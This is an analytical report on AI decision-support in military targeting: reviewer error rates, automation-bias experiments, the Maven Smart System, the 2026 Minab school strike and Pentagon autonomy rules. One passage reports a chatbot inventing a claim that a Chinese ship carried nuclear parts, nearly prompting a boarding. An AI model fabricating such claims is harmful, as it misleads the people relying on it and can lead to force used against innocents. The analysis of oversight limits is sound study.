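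Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, doubts that agents can handle complex tasks reliably. He argues that a language model performs a limited number of calculations for each word or part of a word it writes, so it cannot reliably solve a problem that needs more calculations than its answer allows. Checking every way to pair twenty aircraft with twenty targets, for instance, would mean comparing about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ options. The argument is sound for a model that writes its answer directly, but weaker for an agent, which can hand the problem to ordinary planning software that finds the best pairing without trying them all. The agent still has to give that software the right aircraft, targets and limits.

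Supervising AI agents may prove harder than getting them to calculate. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official says that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Testing 200,000 agents for one working day each would occupy about 800 people for a year, and any of the department's three million personnel can build more without knowing how to program.

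## What the human reviewer can and cannot catch

Armed forces usually answer worries about faulty targeting software by pointing to the person who reviews its output. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, observes that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they presume that human oversight can correct them. That presumption can be tested, because a reviewer, like a recognition model, has inputs, limited time and an error rate that can be measured.

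Suppose a headquarters nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers reject 30 percent of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the correct ones, they approve 70 wrong targets and 855 correct ones. Review has then lowered the share of wrong targets only from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. Counting rejections would not reveal this, because 45 of the 75 rejected targets were correct.

### When the reviewer reads the same faulty record

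A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends heavily on whether they have evidence that the system did not use. If both rely on the same outdated record, as with the clinic that a database still listed as an ammunition depot, the target folder looks the same as it would if the building really were a depot. The reviewer will probably approve the target whether they spend 20 seconds or two hours on it, so the catch rate for errors of this kind is close to zero.

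An overall catch rate can obscure the errors that reviewers cannot detect from their own records. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong nominations come from outdated entries that the reviewers also rely on, and 40 come from other mistakes, such as a mislabelled milk tanker. If reviewers catch none of the 60 and three quarters of the 40, their overall catch rate is 30 percent. Even if they worked perfectly from the same folders, they would catch only ten more.

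A reviewer's own expectations, like a shared record, can lead them to miss the system's mistakes. Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability whose gait was missing from the training data. If the reviewer also finds the movement suspicious, they are likely to miss the mistake.

### Staff and time for 1,000 targets a day

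At 30 minutes each, 1,000 nominations a day take 500 hours to review. That requires about 63 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks or meetings. If everyone gets two days off a week, the headquarters needs about 88 qualified reviewers.

A targeting cell of 20 people working eight-hour shifts, the size used in the American exercises, would have less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets, even if its members did nothing else. At 20 seconds per target, the time an Israeli officer described, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours. A headquarters with 30 reviewers would have to leave 520 nominations for the next day or cut each review to about 14 minutes.

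The time between strikes does not show how long reviews took. A force that hits 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as the United States did at the start of its war with Iran, strikes one every 86 seconds on average. But reviewers work in parallel. If 21 of them are on duty around the clock and each takes 30 minutes per target, together they finish one review about every 86 seconds. Staff may also have prepared the targets months before the first strike. At 30 minutes per target, ten analysts could review 1,000 targets in just over six working days.

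The time since a target was last checked is therefore more informative than the time between strikes. A careful review from last year cannot show that a building has since become a clinic. The next section examines the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which raises the same question.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Automation bias and algorithm aversion have both contributed to deaths. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

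On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

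In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a complicated series of human and machine failures in the two accidents. The Patriot's tracking and its electronic identification of friendly aircraft both failed, and the units' practice was to default to the automated settings.

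Telling crews to trust their software more might have saved the airliner but would not have helped the Tornado, and telling them to trust it less would have had the opposite effect. Both crews lacked a quick way to test a specific claim, such as whether the aircraft was really descending.

### Experiments with the general public

Horowitz and Kahn studied how people use such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features, practised five times, and then judged ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

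Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

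Switching was sometimes right, since some of the advice was correct. The participants had answered only 53 percent of the practice rounds correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The task is more like a junior operator quickly identifying an aircraft than the work of a targeting cell, where staff can usually consult several sources.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a harsher test. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes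 could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 people). In those cases, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41.3 percent in the second. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they never received feedback on whether it was right, yet they rated its ability at the task above their own.

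Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to rely on their memory of an image, with no evidence to recheck, and those who changed their first answer had been less sure of it than those who kept it. An analyst with live video of a lorry is in a much stronger position, but one who sees only a score and a short summary may be closer to the people in this experiment.

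### Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent. These rates are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 12 percent.

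Military training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. As in the original survey, the cadets formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas in a targeting cell the software usually makes its proposal first.

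The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials in both groups, a figure that is probably too high because the measure counts everyone who received correct advice and did not switch. That seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start and so had no reason to switch. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice were counted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

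The cadets switched almost twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent). These descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, although Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. The result shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing, so it is important that such claims are true.

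*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closest to the setting of a targeting cell. It reports two experiments that used a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract as reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

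The study is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. However, it does not measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch, because it compares how readily people approve strikes proposed by software and by colleagues. Reviewers can be warier of software and still miss most of its mistakes. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so participants did not face the pressure from superiors for more targets that the Israeli intelligence officers said they faced in Gaza.

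*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with trainee officers in Australia. Acting as gunners, they watched 20-second clips of a person holding either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of recognition software, and half of the labels were wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly, either for the 54 who saw clear footage or for another 27 who saw blurred footage.

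The second group had only 27 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. More of that group said the labels had influenced them. Many participants said that after the first wrong label they no longer trusted the later ones, including those that were right. That was reasonable, given how often the labels were wrong. The trainees could see the person for themselves, so the setting was closer to a guard post than to a headquarters where staff judge a building from its file.

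People's accounts of their own trust in AI are weaker evidence, because people cannot report errors they failed to notice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise and under some human control. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly.

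### New evidence or a second reviewer

If many errors come from outdated records, fresh evidence will help more than a second reviewer reading the same records. Suppose that, in the earlier example, checking recent imagery adds ten minutes to each review and exposes half of the 60 errors from outdated entries. The table compares this with adding a second reviewer who is as good as the first and uses the old records. All figures are invented.

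| Review of 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong | Wrong nominations that pass | Reviewers per day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, existing records | 70 | 63 |
| Two reviewers, existing records | 62 or 63 | 125 |
| One reviewer, existing records and recent imagery | 40 | 84 |

The imagery requires 21 extra people and prevents 30 more errors, while the second reviewer requires 62 and prevents seven or eight. If most of the errors were mislabelled vehicles, the second reviewer would be far more useful. A headquarters therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes before choosing a remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found the most effective designs get people to question a system's output and verify it independently.

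The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with their answer, even though its agreement was random. A colleague's agreement may well have a similar effect, though the experiments tested only robots.

### Making the reviewer look

Adding a recent image to a folder does not ensure that anyone studies it. The software could block approval until the reviewer has marked the building on a dated image and recorded what has changed since the database entry. Holbrook and colleagues propose similar measures, such as a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the participants were planning healthy meals rather than making military decisions.

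Having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer may not be enough to stop them from deferring to it. The participants in Holbrook's experiments all committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and in most cases of disagreement they still abandoned their own answer. However, a forced comparison gives the reviewer something to check again, which Holbrook's participants did not have.

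The value of explanations is harder to assess. In the Israeli experiments, fuller information about the source data removed the difference in approval between human and AI recommendations. Shereshevsky does not say that it helped people reject wrong targets, and an explanation that makes reviewers more willing to approve good recommendations may also make them more willing to approve bad ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also repeats any errors in its data, just as a language model's answer does when it cites an out-of-date record.

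### Planted errors and limits on pace

A headquarters can measure its catch rate by planting nominations it knows are wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical study of decision support in emergencies, used this method, giving each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers placed the wrong ones in borderline cases to make them realistic, and kept them few so that participants would not lose trust in the system. If a headquarters planted 100 wrong nominations and its reviewers caught 30, the measured catch rate of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

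Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The Australian trainees' loss of trust shows the risk of planting too many errors. The planted cases have to include outdated records as well as obvious mislabelling, or the measured rate will make reviewers look more reliable than they are. A reliable block also has to keep planted cases from ever reaching a firing unit.

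Slowing the pace gives reviewers more time to use the evidence they have. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Greipl thinks time restrictions and other safeguards may reduce the risks but are unlikely to be enough.

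A daily limit would also address the scale of lawful destruction. Shereshevsky gives the example of a staff that once found 100 lawful targets in a year and now receives 50 a day from software. Even if reviewers caught every mistake, the force could cause far more destruction than before without breaking the law.

Reviewers also cannot weigh options the software doesn't show them, such as a plan that a language model never offers or a target that a filter has discarded. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. One remedy is to have reviewers check a random sample of what the software discarded, but this leaves them less time to review the targets it nominates.

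### Machine checks on human mistakes

Software can also catch errors that people make. On the Vincennes, a program that compared the crew's reports with the radar data could have warned them that the aircraft they described as descending was climbing. In a headquarters, software can check whether target coordinates are mistyped, fall on a protected site, or are too close to friendly troops.

The Air Force planning trial that Henley describes somewhat supports the idea, since the best tool's plans were valid about twice as often as the crews'. But the trial tested how well the software wrote plans, which is a different task from finding flaws in someone else's. The software also makes mistakes, and Breaking Defense (2025) points out that subtle ones are harder for people to catch and take more expertise to correct. Machines are well suited to checking fuel, range and distance, while people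 are better placed to judge whether a target still makes sense.

A machine check must also avoid raising too many false alarms. After the review in the first example, 855 correct targets and 70 wrong ones remained. If a check stopped half of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones, it would raise about 78 warnings, of which 35 would be justified. If it stopped half of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the correct ones, it would raise 206 warnings and only 17 percent would be justified, so the staff might soon start dismissing them. Requiring a second officer to clear each warning would make it harder to dismiss one under stress, but each false alarm would then cause a delay.

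## American operations from Somalia to Iran and the strike on the Minab school

American forces began using Maven's recognition models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In 2026 they used Maven Smart System (MSS) in a full-scale war with Iran. The public record of those years has many figures for speed but very few for accuracy. Journalists and investigators have examined one mistaken strike in detail, which hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab.

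### A vehicle near the Baghdadi raid

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after working at an olive press. Most of the American cameras were trained on the compound, and the people watching the video missed the friends' vehicle. Maven's software detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), recounts the case. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

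As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was deciding that the people inside were hostile, which a detection cannot establish. If Maven had missed the vehicle as the analysts did, the two men would probably have survived. Better detection can therefore increase harm to civilians if staff do not also get better at identifying what the software finds.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results, so it remains unclear what evidence the commander had besides the detection.

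### Somalia before and after Maven

In Somalia, American special forces were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. Maven's developers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration there, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

Shabibi's analysis found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the U.S. military introduced Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published in The Intercept, adds that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is well founded, since the Pentagon has published no such evidence. It is much harder to show that Maven caused the increase.

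Shortly before, in March 2017, President Trump had exempted parts of Somalia from rules that required near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. The number of strikes also grew, which can raise total civilian deaths even when deaths per strike fall. In a hypothetical example, 30 strikes kill six civilians in one year and 60 strikes kill nine in the next, so deaths rise by half while deaths per strike fall from 0.20 to 0.15. Looser rules raise deaths per strike, whether or not anyone uses AI, because they allow strikes closer to civilians.

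Maven may also have had little effect on the strikes or the number of people they killed. Kraus reports that the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using its unreliable detections.

A better test would use the period between March and December 2017, when American forces in Somalia had the looser rules but not Maven. Comparing civilian deaths per strike in that period with civilian deaths per strike in 2018 would remove most of the effect of the rule change, though the numbers would be small. Directly comparing strikes with and without Maven would require a record of which strikes it supported. According to Shabibi, even the number of strikes Maven supported in Iraq and Syria is classified.

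### From 85 strikes to 1,000 targets in a day

In February 2024, the military spoke openly for the first time about using Maven to find targets. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg News that the models had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. They had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Moore said people checked the software's work at every step. Its reported accuracy that year was 60 percent, so the reviewers may have had many errors to correct. Central Command did not say how many detections the reviewers rejected.

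Two years later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. According to a White House count cited by Klare, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air-defence sites. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that MSS supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or only that staff used its map.

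The opening day in Iran was about twelve times the size of the February 2024 strikes, mainly because the government ordered a limited reprisal for an attack on American troops in 2024 and the start of a war in 2026. The increase therefore does little to confirm Central Command's earlier claim that new tools let it act on ten times as many targets a day.

The first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a closer comparison. According to a transcript in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, the presenter of an NPR interview with Manson called the first day in Iran nearly double the scale of that campaign. She attributed the thousand targets to the United States and Israel together, while other accounts attribute them to American forces alone. Even a doubling could come from having more missiles and aircraft ready or more months of preparation.

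Preparation probably explains much of the first day's total, which was about three times the 38-day average of about 340 targets a day. Former officers told the news site Semafor that the United States had compiled its lists of fixed Iranian targets over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving ones (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). MSS could still speed up the ranking of the fixed targets and the choice of weapons. But claims that AI "suggested" a thousand targets on the first day, such as the one in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, go beyond the evidence, because the military already knew of many of them.

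By July, American forces were short of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the target list had been "mostly exhausted", yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, who thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

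### How a naval building became a school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images that show that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the school from the base. The images also show that the watchtowers had been removed, the school had three public entrances, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink.

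Girls and boys studied at the school on separate floors, though many reports call it a girls' school. It belonged to a group of more than 30 schools for families with close ties to the Guards or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, but a parent's job does not make a child or a school a lawful target. Other pupils came from the town, many of them from the Baluch minority.

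Anyone could have found the school online. It appeared on Google Maps and had its own website. A Reuters investigation, republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, traced its years of online activity.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target. In 2019 a government analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several more times but nobody corrected the entry.

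The images they used were reportedly seven years old at the time of the strike, so would date from about 2019. A satellite image from 2018 already shows the painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, someone who examined even the old images closely could have recognized a school, so the age of the images cannot be the whole explanation.

Several checks should have caught the error. When a DIA record is old, intelligence officers are expected to compare it with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Central Command is responsible for checking what the agencies send it. It is unclear whether Central Command also asked intelligence agencies to vet the Minab target. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

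The lawyers' review would probably not have helped. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility has no reason to object. The no-strike list did not protect the school either. A former Pentagon official who had worked on civilian protection told Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when the government cut the office responsible.

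Staff may also have ignored explicit warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account from three sources, who said that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials repeatedly bypassed them for "expediency". Because the alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, they would have prompted staff to check the building again but would not have identified it as a school.

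The time pressure came from the demand for an overwhelming opening attack, which meant approving a very large number of targets at once. Nothing about the building required haste, because it could not move and had been a school for about ten years. Ten analysts could have checked the whole first day's list in little more than a working week.

### The morning of 28 February 2026

The first strikes on Iran began at about 9.45 on a Saturday morning, which is a school day there. At 10.15 state media announced that schools would close. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and some arrived in time. One father took his ten-year-old son to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

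Accounts differ on when the missiles struck. The provincial governor said 10.45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The record compiled by Airwars (2026) gives a later time, which has better support. An injured teacher put the first explosion at around 11.16. The mother of one pupil said that the school called her at 11.08 and that her husband, who died along with their daughter, reached it at 11.20, just as a missile hit.

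At least two missiles struck the school, and some witnesses reported three. After the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, and the second missile hit that area. Weapons experts identified fragments as coming from an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to have. Satellite images show at least seven explosions in a line about 325 metres long, across the school and the neighbouring base. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that this pattern pointed to accurate guided weapons rather than stray missiles. The missiles therefore seem to have worked as intended, and the error lay in the choice of building.

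The death toll changed as families and doctors identified the remains, some by DNA. On the day of the strike, Minab's governor said 51 pupils had been killed. State media reported around 150 dead by the next day and later 168. In April the local prosecutor reduced the figure to 156, made up of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child.

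Airwars used several independent sources to identify at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. It puts the toll at 157 to 168 killed and 95 to 111 injured. Airwars does not accept official figures without other evidence, and its count is close to the prosecutor's, so the total is now fairly certain.

### What officials say about the software's part

In March, officials who knew of the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that human error, not new technology, had probably caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources also blamed the thousands of human analysts who build target lists. He added that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have exposed it.

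Software can run such a search, but that does not show that MSS was built to catch this kind of error. MSS processed the Minab record before the strike and apparently produced no warning that stopped it.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a fuller account that Bloomberg published in September, drawn from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The officials blamed poor intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on MSS. Staff had entered the Minab site into MSS along with other candidates, and MSS recommended it as a target for the first day. The software had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

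If that is true, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, which is a form of automation bias. Analysts may check a record if they know that nobody has, but they will probably move on to the next one if they believe the software has already checked it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in MSS or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to two people familiar with its contracts, the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This addresses the charge that MSS malfunctioned, but not the officials' charge that users misunderstood what it did. Training materials and user guides could show whether anyone had told users that MSS did not check for outdated records.

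The March and September accounts are compatible, since the officials explained in March where the error came from and added in September why nobody caught it. People let the record go out of date, and others then trusted a system that passed it on. Just Security had suggested early on that the software might have given an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If staff expected the software to warn them about old records, and the platform displayed such warnings, it is odd that staff ignored them. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from MSS, or different people may have handled different stages. Alerts may also have been so common that staff dismissed them by habit. The system's logs should record which alerts appeared for the Minab record and who dismissed them.

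The mistake could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched.

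MSS may still have made the Minab strike more likely, if it allowed Central Command to approve more targets than its staff could verify. With slower tools, the staff might have had to postpone the strike and might have looked at the site again. They might equally have bombed it a day later, since the base next door was a priority. It isn't clear from the published accounts which would have happened.

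In another case, AI seems to have produced the false information itself. Torpey reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot used by a special operations analyst invented a claim that it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Correcting the target database would not prevent this kind of error. It would address the false entry for Minab, which a chatbot would have repeated even if it never invented anything.

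### The unreleased inquiry and the United Nations' finding

The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab strike by 26 November 2026, almost nine months later, although officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Because the Minab findings are unpublished, everything known about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming a contractor, another agency or the software.

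In May, Admiral Cooper testified that the school strike "correlated with a US strike", but did not accept responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that it might never be possible to say what had happened.

Cooper also said that his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 reported incidents at Iranian schools and health facilities and had linked only Minab to American weapons. Airwars (2026) records that he denied American responsibility for the other 38. He may be right, since Israel was also bombing Iran, but a weekend is little time to examine 39 cases, and the military has not published its evidence.

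The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident, and it reached a similar finding on a strike on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the same experts accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity.

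The mission found that American officers aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and that their failure to verify it "went beyond mere negligence". It did not conclude that they knew they were attacking a school. Just Security's earlier analysis had judged a war-crimes case unlikely unless someone had warned the commanders about the mistaken label. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because that charge requires no intent. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the alerts support the mission's finding that officers knew of a risk, but do not show that anyone knew the building was a school.

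### Changes to MSS and target review

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which relays another Bloomberg report. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for reviewing planned targets again before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

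The use of public sources is the most promising change, because a website or street map can contradict the military's own database. But MSS still cannot correct that database. If staff remove a target in MSS and leave the old database entry in place, the building may reappear in the next list drawn from the database.

No figures exist for how many outdated records the new check catches. If 10 of 1,000 planned targets had become civilian buildings, and the check flagged 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it would flag about 58 targets, including eight of the civilian buildings, and miss the other two. Staff would have far fewer cases to examine closely. But they might also assume that the other 942 targets were safe to strike, because they would have more reason than before to expect a warning about any that weren't. A new clinic with no website could then get through review as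 easily as the school did.

### The comparison nobody has published

To judge whether MSS reduces or increases civilian harm, researchers would have to compare strikes with and without it, under similar rules and against similar targets. They can't make that comparison within the war in Iran, because MSS supported nearly all the American strikes. Earlier wars are hard to use for comparison because their weapons, enemies and rules of engagement were different.

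No one can work out an error rate from the known cases. Minab became known because so many children died there. If a missile destroyed an empty warehouse that the database listed as an ammunition store, there might be no victims and no investigation. Iran also shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so other mistakes may have gone unreported. Counting only Minab, one mistaken building among 13,000 targets, would give a rate below 0.01 percent, which could be too low.

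Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than settling whether a person or a machine should decide. He said militaries don't get AI tools that help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

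The Pentagon could run such a check with what it already has. It could draw 300 of the 13,000 targets at random and give analysts recent images and public records, but not the original target folders. The analysts would establish what each building was on the day of the strike. If the staff had misidentified three of the 300, the best estimate for the whole campaign would be 130 mistaken targets, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 380. Repeating the check for a campaign before MSS would give a first comparison of accuracy, though differences between the wars would complicate it.

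## National rules, testing and company contract terms

No American law appears to require the Pentagon to measure how often its targeting software picks the wrong target. The most detailed American rules apply to weapons that can select targets by themselves, and largely do not cover decision-support software such as Maven Smart System (MSS).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not.

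Weapons of both types must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If they can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must break off or request the operator's input. Military lawyers review them. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times.

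Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, mainly supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles or drones. The deputy secretary can also waive the review, but not the testing, if there is an urgent military need.

The central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot.

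Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgement depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone operator searching a valley may have half an hour. But without a minimum level of judgement, outsiders will struggle to show that any weapon falls short.

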